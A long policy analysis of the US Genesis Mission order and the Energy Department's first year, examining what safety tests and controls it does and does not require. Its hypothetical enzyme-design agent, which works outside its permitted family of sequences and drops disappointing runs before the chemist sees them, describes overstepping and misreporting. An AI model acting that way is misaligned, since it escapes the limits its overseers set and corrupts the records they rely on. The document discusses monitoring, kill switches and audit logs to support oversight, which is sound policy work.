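"Risk-based" is a computer security term for giving the strongest protection to the systems where a breach is most likely or would do the most damage. For a genomics dataset, a risk-based plan would cover theft and corruption of the data, but probably not what a model could learn from it.

The order has AI agents evaluate the experiments under section 3(a)(ii), but no clause requires a person to evaluate the agents.

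Word counts can mislead. TechRadar's *The Trump Administration just launched its own plan for global AI dominance* made a similar search, found no "humanity", "people" or "citizens", and concluded that nothing in the order mentions the common good. But section 5(c) requires Wright to arrange partnerships so that they "maximize public benefit", which surely refers to the common good. A document can also provide for safety in other terms, as the AI Action Plan had done four months earlier, so the clauses that protect something need a closer look.

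### What the protective clauses can and can't prevent

The broadest provision is section 3(b), which requires Wright to run the Platform so that it meets security requirements, including classification rules, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity standards. If the Department does this well, it will be hard for a foreign intelligence service to copy a model's weights or for a supplier to slip a tampered component into a supercomputer. Classification also limits misuse, since a model trained on weapons secrets has to stay on machines that only cleared staff can use.

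But a model can become dangerous without any secret data. One that has learned from thousands of published biology papers might combine them into advice that no single paper contains, and classification would probably not restrict access to that model. According to MeriTalk, Darío Gil, who directs the Mission, told the House Science Committee on 10 December 2025 that access to each model would depend on its training data. He said the Department might share open models trained only on public data but would not export models containing classified information to private companies. "We know that models represent data," he explained, so the Department would treat models as it treats data. This rule is sensible protection against leaks, but it doesn't cover abilities that emerge from harmless-looking data, which is why evaluators test the finished model.

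Section 3(d) required Wright to identify the Mission's first datasets and models by 24 March 2026, with "provenance tracking", a record of each dataset's origin and later changes. He also had to plan how to bring in more data securely. Good provenance records could help the Department discover that someone had planted false measurements in a training set. They would also show which models had trained on a dataset that later turned out to be hazardous. But the clause doesn't require anyone to decide which datasets are too dangerous to use for training, a question similar to the one Biden's revoked data reviews had covered.

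Section 3(e) comes closest to covering accidents in automated laboratories. Wright had until 22 July 2026 to review which federal facilities could run experiments directed by AI, including "the related technical and operational standards needed". Such standards could include an emergency stop, a limit on which chemicals a robot may combine, or a log that the agent can't edit. Any of these would help with misbehaving agents as well as with broken equipment. However, the order requires only a review, which Wright can complete without adopting any standards. The drafters may also have had mostly data formats and equipment interfaces in mind, because robots from different makers can't work together without them.

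The strongest safeguards against misuse are in section 5(c), which covers partners outside the government. Wright must set "uniform and stringent" rules for their access to data and models, require them to comply with export controls, and establish procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users. Vetting could keep out a person with a false identity or a known link to a weapons programme. Export controls could stop a partner from passing certain technology to foreigners. Neither would do much to stop an approved user who later turns to harmful work, and vetting offers little protection once a model's weights have left the Platform. The order provides for some models to leave, since it also requires Wright to write standard "model-sharing agreements".

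The order is less strict with other agencies. Kratsios's plan must include methods under which those that contribute data or computers "are encouraged to implement" suitable security measures, but an agency that did not implement them would not be violating the order.

Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises technology companies, pointed out in *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the Mission could direct large federal investments into dual-use technologies, those with both economic and defence applications. The order never uses the term "dual-use". Its drafters were clearly aware that rivals might want these technologies, but the controls they wrote mostly govern who gets access.

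### An agent that designs enzymes

Suppose a university chemist wants an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic faster, and asks to use a Genesis agent connected to a robotic laboratory. The agent proposes a few hundred protein sequences. Robots put the matching genes into bacteria, grow the bacteria, extract the enzymes and measure how much plastic each one digests. The agent then uses the results to design the next batch. The system is fast largely because nobody checks each batch.

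The chemist doesn't work for the government, so she needs approval under Wright's access rules and vetting procedures before she can start. The order doesn't specify which official decides, or whether that official must examine her project as well as her identity. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), lists who can use the Platform and how vetting will work among the details still to be settled. The vetting applies to "users and collaborators", which presumably means people and organisations. If so, the agent needs no approval of its own and works under hers.

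No one has to test the agent before it begins. The chemist will soon find out whether the agent's enzymes digest plastic, and Gil seems to have had this kind of check in mind when Representative Webster asked him about guardrails at the December hearing. According to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarised the session, Gil answered that laboratory experiments would test the models' predictions against physical reality. This is a good test of scientific accuracy, but an enzyme that digests plastic could easily pass it while also turning a harmless compound into a toxic one, and an agent could pass it by dropping disappointing runs before the chemist sees them.

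Suppose also that her instructions limit the agent to one family of enzymes, and that it tries sequences from outside the family because they score better. A technician notices a week later. The order doesn't require him to tell anyone, or require anyone to stop the agent. Wright's yearly report might list the new enzymes among the "measurable scientific advances".

If a hacker had made the agent do the same thing, it would be a cybersecurity incident, and the federal standards behind section 3(b) would probably require a report. This is an inference from the text, but it suggests that reporting depends heavily on whether an outsider caused the problem.

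### What the silence means in law

An executive order is a president's instruction to officials about how to use powers they already have. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, it can't create new legal authority or funding. Section 7 of the Genesis order requires officials to carry it out consistently with existing law and preserves the powers that law gives agencies. The order's silence on safety therefore doesn't exempt the laboratories from any rule or stop Wright from requiring tests. But it does mean that no test has a deadline or an official waiting for the result, so a test could be skipped without anyone noticing.

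Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Energy Department to build tools that test AI models for weapons knowledge, so the limits on executive orders don't explain the Genesis order's omission.

The clauses that do exist are hard for outsiders to enforce. Section 7 creates no new right that anyone could enforce in court against the government, so if Wright neglected the vetting, it would be up to the President to correct him. Orrick's *Trump Launches AI "Genesis Mission"* (2025) told clients that the order imposes no obligations on private companies, although a company that joined as a partner would have to accept the Department's conditions by contract.

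Money is a further constraint. Sokhansanj and Arnold connect the early work to section 50404 of the 2025 budget law, which gave the Department $150 million through September 2026 for "transformational artificial intelligence models". The order doesn't mention that law. In *The Genesis Mission*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expected the Department to have to reorganise existing resources, with some research programmes losing funds to the Platform. According to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, Congress was still considering further appropriations when the Department was preparing its first awards. Officials in Washington wouldn't be requesting safety test results, and a laboratory director who wanted the tests would probably have to pay for them from the same budget as the research.

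Existing rules fill some of the gaps in the enzyme example. A biosafety committee would normally review work with engineered bacteria before it starts, but it would approve a plan written by people, and this agent revises its plan with every batch. Classification rules would apply if the agent used secret data, and procurement rules might apply if the laboratory bought the system. An acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) sets mandatory terms for contracts in which AI is a predominant function, but it carries out a White House memorandum on "unbiased AI principles", which addresses bias rather than the risk of an enzyme making a toxin.

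The rules on the government's own use of AI come closer to covering the agent's behaviour. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and management, requires minimum precautions for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment and human oversight. It tells agencies to stop using a system if they can't properly reduce its risks. According to the National Law Review's summary, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. Whether the enzyme agent would qualify is debatable. One could argue that it would if a bad design might injure a technician, or that it wouldn't because this is ordinary laboratory research.

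The Energy Department decided a similar question one way in its own policy, then reversed that decision a month later. Wright approved the Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 29 December 2025. It defined generative AI as models that produce synthetic content resembling their input data, which seems broad enough to include a model that writes protein sequences. The policy exempted basic and applied research, but not research to develop particular applications "for the Department's or our Nation's use, such as the Genesis Mission". Users had to check outputs in proportion to the risk. The Department's Chief AI Officer had to approve every high-impact use, and staff had to report unanticipated incidents with a "legal or binding significant effect" to that officer.

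In the version of 28 January 2026, the Department of Energy kept the exemption for research but removed the exception that had excluded Genesis from it. The department labelled the amendment an administrative change and gave no reason.

The practical loss may be small. The high-impact rules were not due to take effect until 2 April 2026, and the reporting duty would not have covered most cases of an agent straying from its instructions, because those cases have no legal effect. In both versions, contractors, who employ most laboratory staff, stay under older rules for their use of generative AI. Still, the December policy had placed Genesis applications under rules for human oversight of AI, which the order itself did not do.

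Biden's safety rule for agencies that release biology and chemistry models has also lapsed. It ended in June 2026, along with the memorandum that contained it. If the Genesis order left the rule out because it was already in force, that reason no longer applies.

### Why the order might be silent

The order gives no reason for its omissions, so every explanation is partly a guess.

The most charitable explanation for the omissions is that Genesis is a science programme, so the order is about science. There is decent evidence for this. At the launch, Kratsios told reporters that AI would automate experiments and predict "everything from protein folding to fusion plasma dynamics", according to Axios' *Trump orders wide-ranging "Genesis Mission" to boost AI research* (2025). *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025) concentrated on supercomputers, partnerships and competition with China,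 and did not discuss model safety. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI risk, seems to have taken the programme this way. In *Trump Announces Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI*, MacKenzie welcomed the order on the group's behalf as a good use of AI.

Gil's idea of trustworthy AI also comes from science. According to McKenzie, Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in the journal *Science* that researchers must use AI to produce verifiable results, with data, methods and code open to public scrutiny. Openness is a good remedy for unreliable research, but it can make misuse easier when the result is a dangerous biological design.

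This explanation is incomplete, because the order isn't confined to science. It also covers trade secrets, patents, licensing and supply chains, and it lists biotechnology among its fields. Its precautions seem to be aimed at theft and leaks.

Alternatively, the order's drafters may have considered safety the job of other agencies. The Action Plan had given frontier-model testing to CAISI and interpretability research to DARPA, and the drafters might well have wanted to avoid duplication, which section 5 of the order warns against. Yet the order doesn't refer the Department to either agency. CAISI's work also centres on companies' frontier models, and an enzyme agent built in a national laboratory could easily fall outside it.

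CAISI's absence from the Genesis order is weak evidence about attitudes to safety in general. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that even a June 2026 order on testing the cyber abilities of AI models gave CAISI no role, so the White House may leave CAISI out for reasons that have little to do with an order's topic.

The omission may also have been a deliberate political choice. The administration had objected to "safety" as a heading for much of 2025, and Axios linked the launch to its wish to limit government regulation of AI. At the December hearing, Gil said slowness was the "one single failure mode" he feared, according to Nimitz Tech, because an adversary who moved faster might end up 1,000 times better rather than 10 percent better. Someone who believes this will see extra tests mainly as a delay. The January change to the Department's policy also suggests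 a political choice, though a lawyer could have made the same edit just to clarify the scope of a research exemption.

But dislike of the word "safety" can't fully explain the omission, since the same White House had recommended interpretability research and tests for weapons risks in July under other names. Most likely, the drafters started from the Plan's section on science, which barely mentions safety, and added the protections that a department with nuclear secrets already knows how to provide. Gil's replies in December fit this reading. When Representative Hurd asked how the Department would keep AI discoveries from helping adversaries, Gil described a framework for deciding which research should be open, proprietary or restricted. His answer was about who may see the research, and in the newsletter's summary he did not mention what an agent might do on its own.

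### Whether the order is an opening for oversight

LawAI's commentators, Sokhansanj and Arnold, are more hopeful about the same text. They argue that the order gives the government a "timely opportunity" to learn how to oversee science done with AI, because the Department will run the whole system and its laboratories already have the right expertise. Their main example is biology. AI and automated laboratories can make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens, and the White House had not finished revising several of its biosafety policies when it launched Genesis. They think this makes the revisions more urgent, and that the Mission gives the administration a natural place to work on them.

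CSIS's experts were less encouraged. They warned that models trained on sensitive federal data "could leak dual-use insights", and judged that the order acknowledges the tension between security and openness but provides no framework to govern it. Their account of what was missing in November 2025 is compatible with LawAI's account of what officials could still add.

The Department's control over access is the best support for LawAI's case. The Department owns the laboratories and supercomputers that the Platform depends on, and Wright already has to write the partnership agreements and vetting procedures. He could use them to require that someone test an agent before it controls a robot, that the laboratory keep a log that the agent cannot access, and that users report any run in which the agent exceeded its instructions. The enzyme chemist would sign these terms along with the rules on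 data. None of this requires a new law, and a laboratory could try the terms on one instrument first.

Sokhansanj and Arnold acknowledge that federal rules can clearly govern federally funded research but may not apply to a private scientist who takes a federal model and does the laboratory work independently, or to a company that builds a similar platform. If Genesis succeeds, its data will also improve such outside systems.

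Another difficulty is that this opportunity has no deadline and depends on Wright, Gil or their successors wanting to use it. In January 2026 the Department dropped the wording that had brought Genesis research under its generative AI policy a month earlier. If officials do want firmer powers, they can ask for them under section 6, which requires Wright's yearly report to include any "needs or recommendations for authorities". He could request a duty to report AI incidents, and money for staff to read the reports.

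## Safety in the plans, funding calls and projects of the first year

The order left Wright and Gil free to add safety tests and safeguards as they built the programme. In the year after the signing, the Department published a list of scientific challenges, a large funding call and several fact sheets, and it chose nearly 300 projects. These documents contain somewhat more about safety than the order does. The Department invited proposals on AI security and promised benchmarks that would cover safety. But none of its 26 challenges is about the safety of AI itself, and the most detailed controls on AI agents are non-binding recommendations from a working meeting.

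### A law that pays for self-improving models

Congress began paying for part of this work more than four months before Trump signed the order. Section 50404 of the budget law of 4 July 2025 gave the Department of Energy $150 million for AI models. It requires the Energy Secretary to have the national laboratories work with American industry to clean and structure the Department's scientific data for AI, according to the U.S. Code's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Research Program*. He must also "initiate seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering" that draw on those data. Scientists will get the models through the American science cloud, a shared computing service, according to the summary in ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*.

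Congress did not define "self-improving". The term could describe something as modest as a chemistry model that retrains itself whenever a robotic laboratory returns new measurements, or as advanced as an AI system that writes training code and designs its own successor. Either way, safety tests go out of date faster. If a laboratory finds in March that its chemistry model gives no useful help with nerve agents, and the model then learns from several thousand new reactions, the laboratory cannot assume that the result still holds in June.

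The answer to all five questions is "no" for Section 50404. This is limited evidence of what Congress wanted, because Congress passed the law through budget reconciliation. Senate rules let members strike a provision from a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a duty to test models could easily have been struck for that reason.

On 13 November 2025, the Department of Energy (2025) asked companies and researchers for ideas, due by 14 January, about a public-private consortium that would prepare the data and develop the self-improving models. In December, with the request still open, the Department announced awards (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025) that launched the science cloud and the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon. According to the Department's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for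 Science*, ModCon will "build and deploy" self-improving models. Congress had asked only for seed efforts. By the time anyone replied in January to suggest safety tests, the Department had already chosen who would build the models, though it could still use the replies to design later funding.

ModCon has a team called "Safety and Security", alongside others called "Model Evaluation" and "AI Self Improvement", according to a chart in the Department of Energy's slides on the programme. The chart gives only the names, so the "Safety and Security" team might test whether models help with weapons, or it might work only on access controls.

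### The 26 challenges

The Department of Energy published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, six more than the order required, as Zhang (2026) reported for the American Institute of Physics (AIP). For each challenge, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes a problem, an "AI solution", the Department's qualifications and the benefit to the country.

None of the 26 challenges is about the safety of AI. None covers testing whether a model has dangerous knowledge, keeping an agent within its instructions, or detecting when a model is concealing a result. The word "safety" appears, but mostly in the nuclear sense. Challenge 5 is to deliver nuclear energy that is "faster, safer, cheaper", and challenge 24 is to keep nuclear materials away from proliferators. In both, AI is a tool for reducing a danger that comes from something else.

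Challenge 25 is harder to classify. In it, the Department describes the regulatory processes at its high-hazard nuclear facilities as slow and fragmented, and the policies behind them as "mostly well-intended" but incompatible with the urgency of weapons production. Language models and agents would read the safety requirements, automate safety analyses and write work plans, which would cut planning and documentation time by more than half. The AI's reliability would affect nuclear safety, because a model that misses a hazard could contribute to an accident. The Department seems aware of this, since it calls for ways to verify the AI's outputs and for complete audit logs.

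Ten of the challenges include some check of this kind on the AI.

| Challenge | What the AI would do | Check on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manufacturing | Support decisions in factories | Human in the loop |
| 5. Nuclear energy | Help design, license, build and operate reactors | Human in the loop; explainable AI |
| 12. Materials for nuclear deterrence | Invent and test plutonium purification methods | Scientists review the best options |
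| 14. Materials design | Predict, make and measure new materials | "Interpretable, trustworthy" systems |
| 20. Nuclear emergencies | Combine sensor data and intelligence reports | Red-teaming; auditable human approval |
| 22. Nuclear research facilities | Schedule and steer experiments | Approval gates; audit logs |
| 23. Weapons design and production | Improve designs and manufacturing together | Human in the loop; auditable controls |
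| 24. Nonproliferation | Detect signs of illicit nuclear activity | Continuous testing and red-teaming |
| 25. Nuclear facility safety | Automate safety analyses and work plans | Tests of AI outputs; audit logs |
| 26. Nuclear forensics | Trace nuclear material to its origin | Auditability; expert oversight |

These checks are useful, but each applies to only one project, and the document describes plans rather than binding terms. How much a human in the loop can catch also depends on what that person sees. In challenge 12, agents would compress months of work on plutonium purification into days and "deliver only the best options to scientists for review". The scientists wouldn't see the runs that the agents discarded, which might well include a misreported result or a dangerous side reaction. An audit log of the whole campaign would help, but the Department doesn't mention one for this challenge.

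Explainability is closer to safety research. An explainable model might show a reactor operator which sensor readings led to a warning. Interpretability research is broader and would also cover cases where a model's stated reasons are false. Teams working on challenge 14 could produce some interpretability research as a by-product, because the Department wants materials models that people can interpret.

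Seven of the ten challenges in the table belong to NNSA. The civilian challenges that involve the most autonomy have much less on safety. Challenge 13, on autonomous laboratories, covers robotics, real-time feedback and AI-generated hypotheses, but includes no approval step, log or emergency stop. Challenge 3, on biotechnology, aims at "designing biology on demand" with AI that guides autonomous experiments. It mentions biosecurity once, in a list of fields that would benefit. The difference probably comes from institutional habit. People who handle plutonium expect to justify each step, while civilian biologists rely on separate biosafety rules that people writing a research agenda may not have thought to repeat.

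The list of challenges has grown since February as other agencies joined. The article *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* counts 33, and Gil's examples in November included space and childhood cancer. The article also describes a pilot fellowship, a four-year doctoral programme that trains students in "superintelligence" alongside a scientific or engineering discipline. A student in the programme might be able to write a thesis on why agents hide failed runs, though no challenge in the February list covers that topic.

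### The consortium and the funding call

The Department also set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, a membership body separate from ModCon that helps companies, universities and laboratories find partners. According to the Department, the consortium's working groups cover model development and validation, data standards, computing infrastructure, and robotics. "Validation" usually means checking a model's predictions against measurements to test scientific accuracy. The robotics group could take up emergency stops. But no group is dedicated to safety, misuse or alignment, so members who care about these have no obvious place to work on them together.

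On 17 March 2026 the Department of Energy issued its main funding call, with expected funding of $293.76 million. Section 50404 was among the call's legal authorities. Small teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months (Phase I), and larger teams could apply for three-year awards (Phase II). The call covered 17 of the 26 challenges, as well as four topics that cut across them. NNSA was to fund the security challenges separately, so only three of the ten challenges with checks on the AI were open to applicants under this call.

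One of the cross-cutting topics, "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows", offers money for protecting models. The Department is worried about attackers who steal research, disrupt it or steer it towards false conclusions. For example, an attacker could slip false measurements into a materials database. A model that trained on them would learn a wrong relationship between an alloy's composition and its strength, and its predictions might look plausible enough that nobody checked. The Department asked for three kinds of tool:

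- AI tools that probe scientific models for weaknesses, then strengthen them and measure any loss of accuracy.
- Automated checks of where data came from and whether anyone has tampered with them, fast enough for a supercomputer.
- Monitors that detect an attack on a model during training or use, and limit the damage in real time.

This is mostly AI security, although the first kind overlaps with the adversarial robustness research that the AI Action Plan had grouped with interpretability and control. Monitors that detect when an intruder has pushed a model towards a false conclusion might also detect when an agent reaches one by itself. The Department wrote that the monitors must detect hostile attacks but need not be limited to them, so a team could also propose to monitor for misbehaving agents, provided it still built the defence against intruders.

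Two other parts of the call use the word "trustworthy". For scientific software, it covers guarantees of numerical correctness, reproducible results and estimates of uncertainty. For mathematical reasoning, it covers models with provably better abilities at deriving and checking theories. Both make errors easier to find, but neither would stop a model from correctly deriving something harmful. The topic that includes mathematical reasoning also seeks agents that "autonomously formulate hypotheses", design experiments to test them and refine their understanding from the results. The behaviour of such agents most needs testing.

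#### How reviewers judge a proposal

Under the review criteria for technical approach, reviewers ask whether the applicants have identified "potential challenges and risks" and have reasonable plans to mitigate them. This most naturally means project risks, such as a late instrument or a dataset that is too small. For applied technology, reviewers also ask whether the tests reflect realistic operating conditions, and whether the project considers environmental impact and safety over the life of the application. A determined reviewer could use these criteria to ask what happens if an agent exceeds its instructions, but nothing in them prompts that question. The criteria for the team, commercial potential and budget do not concern the model's behaviour.

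Applicants probably paid more attention to "AI advantage". In its slides, the Department tells Phase I teams to demonstrate a research workflow that uses AI and to evaluate concretely what the AI adds. After six months, or nine with an extension, the Department decides whether a team may compete for a larger award, and it expects to choose only a small fraction of teams. For example, a battery team might show that its agent found a better electrolyte in two weeks than chemists had found in a year. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* says AI advantage will decide every proposal, and lists autonomous experimental campaigns as one form of it. An AI agent seems to have compiled that part of the presentation, so it is weak evidence of how reviewers score proposals.

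Teams have to compare their AI with a baseline, which should discourage exaggerated claims. But a go/no-go review also gives them a reason to keep an agent running when they should pause it and spend a week investigating an odd result. The Department could offset this by giving teams credit for finding and reporting problems.

Elsewhere in the call, "risk" refers to risks posed by the applicant. The Department reviews past audits and performance, checks for undue foreign influence and may refuse an award if it can't reduce a serious risk. People who need access to its computers may have to pass individual vetting. Like the vetting in the order, this is a safeguard against misuse, and it has the same weakness because it assesses people and not what a model can do.

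The Department lists screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders among the conditions on awards. This screening would matter a great deal for an AI-designed enzyme. But the Department states that the call's administrative provisions do not apply to its national laboratories, which work under their own contracts. The provisions may also not apply to teams with "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that the Department expected to use widely. Other federal rules or a laboratory's own contract might still require screening, but the funding call doesn't guarantee it.

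Those agreements could nevertheless be convenient for adding safety terms. The Department planned standard, non-negotiable versions so that projects could start quickly, and in one version it pays only when a team completes a milestone. A standard clause on agent logs would apply to many teams, and in the version with milestone payments, a test for unwanted behaviour could be one of the milestones.

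### What the models team promises to test

The clearest promise of safety testing is in the Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*. The team draws on all 17 national laboratories. It builds scientific models, adapts companies' frontier models to the Department's needs, and combines them into agents that can run simulations, experiments and production. Under the heading "Evaluation and Assurance", the Department promises open tools and benchmarks to test each model's "robustness, generalizability, scientific validity, and safety".

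A model that predicts when a steel part will crack is robust if a slightly noisy sensor reading doesn't change its answer much. It generalises if it also works for steels unlike those in its training data. It is scientifically valid if its predictions obey known physics and agree with experiments. A benchmark turns each property into a standard set of problems with a score, so that people can compare models and see whether a new version is worse.

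The Department doesn't explain what "safety" means here. It could mean that a chemistry model never recommends an explosive mixture, that it refuses to help design a toxin, or that an agent stays within its permissions. Each of these needs a different test. A set of questions with known answers would be enough to test for explosive mixtures. For toxins, experts would have to judge how much the model helps someone who wants to cause harm. To see whether an agent stays within its permissions, testers would have to watch it work, ideally on tasks where breaking a rule would improve its score.

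The promise is still significant because it applies to every model and includes safety by name, which the order did not do. Open tools would also let outside researchers repeat the tests. But the promise only partly amounts to a testing requirement, because the fact sheet sets no benchmark, deadline or minimum score and names no official who must act on a bad result. The function is also meant to measure productivity gains, and that work could easily take priority in a programme that aims to double scientific productivity.

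The people a pathogen-knowledge benchmark is meant to guard against could learn from it if it were public, and developers could train a model on the published questions until it scored well without becoming safer. NNSA's nuclear tests needed classified facilities for a similar reason. A serious safety benchmark would probably need to keep some questions private, perhaps while publishing the scores.

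Companies' frontier models usually come with some safeguards, and CAISI or the developer may already have tested them. But training on the Department's scientific data can add abilities and weaken refusals, so tests of the original model don't fully apply to the adapted version. Biden's 2024 memorandum told NNSA to test models after fine-tuning where appropriate. The fact sheet promises tests of "each model", which ought to include the adapted versions. The team also plans a catalogue with a card describing every model and agent, which would be a sensible place to record the test results.

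CAISI has no part in the fact sheet, the challenges or the consortium's working groups. The Department is connected to CAISI through a separate agreement with NIST.

### Controls on agents

The most practical safety work in these documents concerns agents. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's presentation includes recommendations from a Genesis Mission Agents Working Meeting. Their main principle is that developers should give an agent the least autonomy that delivers the scientific value they need, and increase it only when records, tests and experience support the increase. The meeting proposed four levels of autonomy.

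| Level | Typical work | Minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory analysis | Literature searches, coding help, hypotheses | Logs, a spending cap and a list of permitted tools; human review is optional |
| 2. Supervised workflow | A simulation campaign with known tools but an uncertain path | Review of the plan, checkpoints and approval for costly steps |
| 3. Validated, repeatable workflow | Repeated analyses and benchmark runs | Fixed steps and software versions, regression tests and signed outputs |
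| 4. Facility or safety-relevant work | Instruments, regulated work and physical systems | A deterministic protocol, minimal permissions, independent monitoring and a kill switch |

The enzyme agent that went outside its permitted family of sequences would be at level 4, because it controls robots. With minimal permissions, it might not have been able to order genes outside that family. Under independent monitoring, the record would come directly from the instruments, so the agent couldn't omit disappointing runs unnoticed. A technician who saw the problem could use a kill switch to stop the agent.

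Under the recommendations, developers would also keep an "Agent Run Record" of every serious run, with the agent's plans, tool calls, errors and results, and every human correction. They would then assess how the agent worked as well as its final answer, including whether it respected its permissions and the sensitivity of the data, and whether it could recover from a failure without hiding changed assumptions. These are tests for unwanted behaviour, although the meeting presented them as part of scientific credibility. The proposed methods include red-teaming, expert review, sampled audits and the use of other AI models as judges.

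The levels work best for physical and financial risks. An agent that only designs protein sequences on a screen could count as exploratory analysis, with optional human review, even though the design itself might be dangerous. A rule based on the agent's knowledge as well as the systems it can act on would cover such cases. The run record would give investigators what they need after an incident, but the meeting's recommendations did not include reporting incidents to anyone outside the project.

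The recommendations are voluntary, but the meeting suggested a way to encourage compliance. Developers would have to register an agent, evaluate it and put it under governance before it could become a shared capability of the Platform. This would give a reason to comply only to teams that want others to use their agents.

Some agents were already in use before most of this material appeared. According to AIP, Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that the Department had built workflows in which supercomputers run experiments autonomously and act on the results.

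### The first awards

At a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, the Department announced the first projects from the funding call. The Department of Energy (2026) described them as nearly 300 research teams that would develop and demonstrate "AI-enabled scientific workflows". Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, counted 278 awards, 87 of them led by laboratories.

AIP reported a little over $250 million for the research awards from the Department's budget, which is much more plausible than Skinner's statement that the projects would share up to $5 billion. AIP's figure averages about $0.9 million per award, whereas $5 billion would average $18 million, more than the call's $15 million maximum for the largest awards. The $5 billion figure appears in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), and by November reporters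 were attributing it to commitments from agencies across the government.

Further awards followed in October. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil counted 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals in November, with another $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners. These totals don't show how much went to the cybersecurity topic or to work on trustworthy models. Even if those teams did well, they would mainly protect models from attackers and check calculations, because that is what the Department asked for.

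### What Gil has said about risk

Gil's public remarks help show what the programme's leaders mean by a safe system. In early 2026 he told FedScoop (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*) that red-team and blue-team exercises had been part of all the programme's work "from day one". One team uses AI to attack the programme's systems, the other uses AI to defend them, and both learn from the result. He said teams had already built this into the demonstrations they showed him.

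Gil's red-teaming exercise is good security practice, and he said explicitly that he had AI-driven cyberattacks in mind. The red-teaming in Biden's 2023 order was broader because it also tested the model's own behaviour. Gil's exercise could show that an intruder can't reach a biology model and still not show what the model would tell an authorised user.

He responded to broader worries in February at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reported that he acknowledged concern in the AI community about scaling up these systems rapidly. He expected that showing what the systems could do for fusion or quantum computing would win over detractors, and that a generation of scientists who grew up with AI would change attitudes.

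Such a demonstration would answer people who doubt that AI is useful, but it wouldn't reassure people who worry because the systems are capable. A model good enough to speed up fusion research might worry them more. Gil also said that everybody should be able to participate, and critics could do so if the Department invited them to design tests. The article is a short summary, so he may have said more about risk than it reports.

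These remarks and his answers at the December hearing cover accuracy, access and cyberattack. In these accounts he doesn't discuss agents that pursue the wrong goal.

### The demonstration and the annual report

Wright had until 21 August 2026 to seek to demonstrate a first version of the Platform. Gil had already promised in January to deliver versions "on an ongoing basis, based on an agile methodology", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. Frequent releases make mistakes easier to fix, but they also mean that one safety test before launch isn't enough, because the models and tools may change the following month.

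By the programme's first anniversary, the Department had unveiled the Platform, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The article doesn't give the date of the unveiling, so the reader can't tell from it whether Wright met the August deadline. It covers money, partnerships, datasets and instruments in need of upgrades, but does not mention risks from AI. For the second year, Gil planned more funding for the challenges, more training and fellowships, and further work on the Platform.

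Tight funding may limit any safety work Gil adds. Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for Genesis, and both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis-related work. In November, Gil also had to rebut reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Safety tests paid for from laboratory budgets would compete with research programmes whose staff already feel short of money.

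Wright's first annual report to the President was due on 24 November 2026. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* says that Gil's office issued a progress report around that date to mark the anniversary, along with a letter from Gil to the research community. The article links the progress report to achievements such as record laboratory budgets and the consortium's growth to more than 70 partners, but doesn't say whether it is the report the order requires. The order does not require Wright to publish his report, so he could have given the President a frank account of what the Platform's models can do without the public seeing it.

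## Federal testing of frontier models in 2026 and the link with CAISI

While the Energy Department was choosing its first Genesis projects, other agencies were building a system for testing companies' frontier models before release. The Department has only a small role in that system. The Department was a founding member of TRAINS, the taskforce on national-security risks that CAISI convenes, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gives the Energy Secretary a part in protecting AI from theft and attack. Executive Order 14409, which set up the main testing scheme, gives the Department no task by name.

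### CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before and after public release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 such evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since the Biden administration, so at least five leading developers now had some arrangement with it.

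Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. When an ordinary chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester learns only that the refusal worked for that wording. Testing a version without refusals shows what someone could get from the model by stealing it or getting around its safeguards. These results would be useful to a Genesis team that adapts a company's model, because further training on the Department's data can weaken refusals.

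The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where experts can question models about weapons in detail. NNSA's facilities would be an obvious place to ask the nuclear questions, but NIST's announcement doesn't give a location.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. Six days later, however, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) that the Commerce Department had taken down its announcement. The link led to an error page and later to CAISI's website. Neither the Department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters.

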